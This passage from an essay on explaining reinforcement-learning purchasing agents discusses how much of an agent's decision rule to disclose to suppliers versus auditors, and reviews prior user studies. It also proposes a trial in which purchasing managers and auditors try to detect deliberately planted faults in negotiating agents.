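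Those responders read only a general description, which contained nothing they could exploit. An auditor needs a far more exact explanation, such as the two-question tree for the example agent. A seller who read that tree would learn that the agent offers everyone $42 once fewer than four rounds are left, and would have no reason to accept $38 before then. By the earlier rollout figures, the buyer's expected gain would then fall from $8.00 to at most $7.60, a loss of at least $4,000 over ten thousand such negotiations.

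A firm could instead publish a vaguer account, such as that the agent "considers the time available and the supplier's recent conduct". Suppliers could not exploit a statement this vague, but auditors could not use it to check anything either.

Giving the exact account only to the auditor, under a duty of confidentiality, is probably the best arrangement for most purchasing agents. However, a supplier that sells to the firm every week could still learn much of the rule by experimenting. It could concede $3 in one negotiation and $1 at the same stage of the next, and compare the results, $38 and $42. Confidentiality also doesn't help suppliers who think the agent is unfair, since they have to rely on the auditor's judgment. And if the agent settles workers' terms of employment, Article 86 of the AI Act may entitle those workers to their own explanation.

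Some findings, however, are safe to publish. An auditor who has established that a supplier's name doesn't affect the agent's offers can tell every supplier, because knowing this won't help any of them get a better price. The conditions that do affect the offers can stay confidential.

### Who the readers were

| Study | Agent trained by reinforcement learning? | Negotiation? | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
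| Koeman and colleagues | No | Yes | Crowd workers |
| Luu; Germanov | No | Yes | People with a technical background, mostly or all students |
| Erlei and colleagues | No | Single offer, no bargaining | Crowd workers |
| Zahedi and colleagues | No | Simulated by AITA | Computing and engineering students |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | Yes | No | Online participants |
| Amitai and colleagues | Yes | No | Crowd workers, mostly with little knowledge of AI |
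| Singh and colleagues | Yes | No | Online participants |
| Choudhury and colleagues | No | No | Crowd workers; adults recruited mainly through a university |

None of these studies used a negotiating agent trained by reinforcement learning, and none reports recruiting professional auditors or purchasing staff. It is hard to guess how such people would differ from the participants. Auditors are used to looking for faults and may be less easily satisfied by a fluent explanation. Purchasing managers know how human buyers behave, which could help them spot odd bids or make them too quick to accept an explanation that sounds familiar.

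Tests with human readers are fairly rare. A 2021 review by Keane and colleagues, cited by Choudhury and colleagues, found that only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods included a user evaluation, and 7% used one to compare methods. AXIS's scores came from another language model, so they can't replace tests with people.

### A trial that would settle the question

Researchers could start with the planted rules described earlier and train 12 buyer's agents by reinforcement learning. Six would have a fault, such as low offers to generous sellers, overspending near the deadline or worse offers to suppliers with certain names. The other six would be sound, though the behavior of some could look odd. The readers would be purchasing managers and auditors with no technical training.

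A study of whether explanations help would give all readers the same negotiation records and the same amount of time. One group would get only the records. Each of the other groups would also get either counterfactual statements, a decision tree, an explanation written by a language model or a table of behavioural test results. Readers would predict each agent's offers in new states, including some in which a sensible human buyer would bid differently from the agent. They would then say whether the agent had a fault and, if so, what it was. Agents built from readable rules would need a separate comparison, because their rules are part of the agent.

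The score for finding faults has to count false alarms. Suppose one reader flags five of the six faulty agents but also four of the six sound ones, while another flags four faulty agents and one sound one. The first reader catches more faulty agents but is hardly better than someone who flags everything. Subtracting the share of sound agents flagged from the share of faulty ones flagged gives the first reader 0.17 and the second 0.50. If readers' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.35, 50 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two groups. Five groups would need 250 professionals, which would be expensive but feasible.

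For a few of the faulty agents, the researchers would give some readers an explanation that hides the fault, such as the one-question tree with 96% fidelity. If these readers missed the faults more often than readers with only the records, the explanations would be doing harm that an average score could mask. The researchers would also ask readers how much they liked each explanation and trusted each agent, to see whether those ratings are related to catching faults.

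The most important comparison would set trees and counterfactuals against the table of behavioural test results. If these explanations helped readers catch no more faults than the table did, the sceptics would be right that an auditor does not need them.

A second experiment would measure what each kind of disclosure costs a firm by comparing prices and the share of completed deals across four groups. People in every group would sell to one of the sound agents and be paid according to their profit. The first group would know nothing about the agent, the second would know only that it was a program, the third would have its exact rule, and the fourth would have an auditor's statement that it ignores the seller's name.
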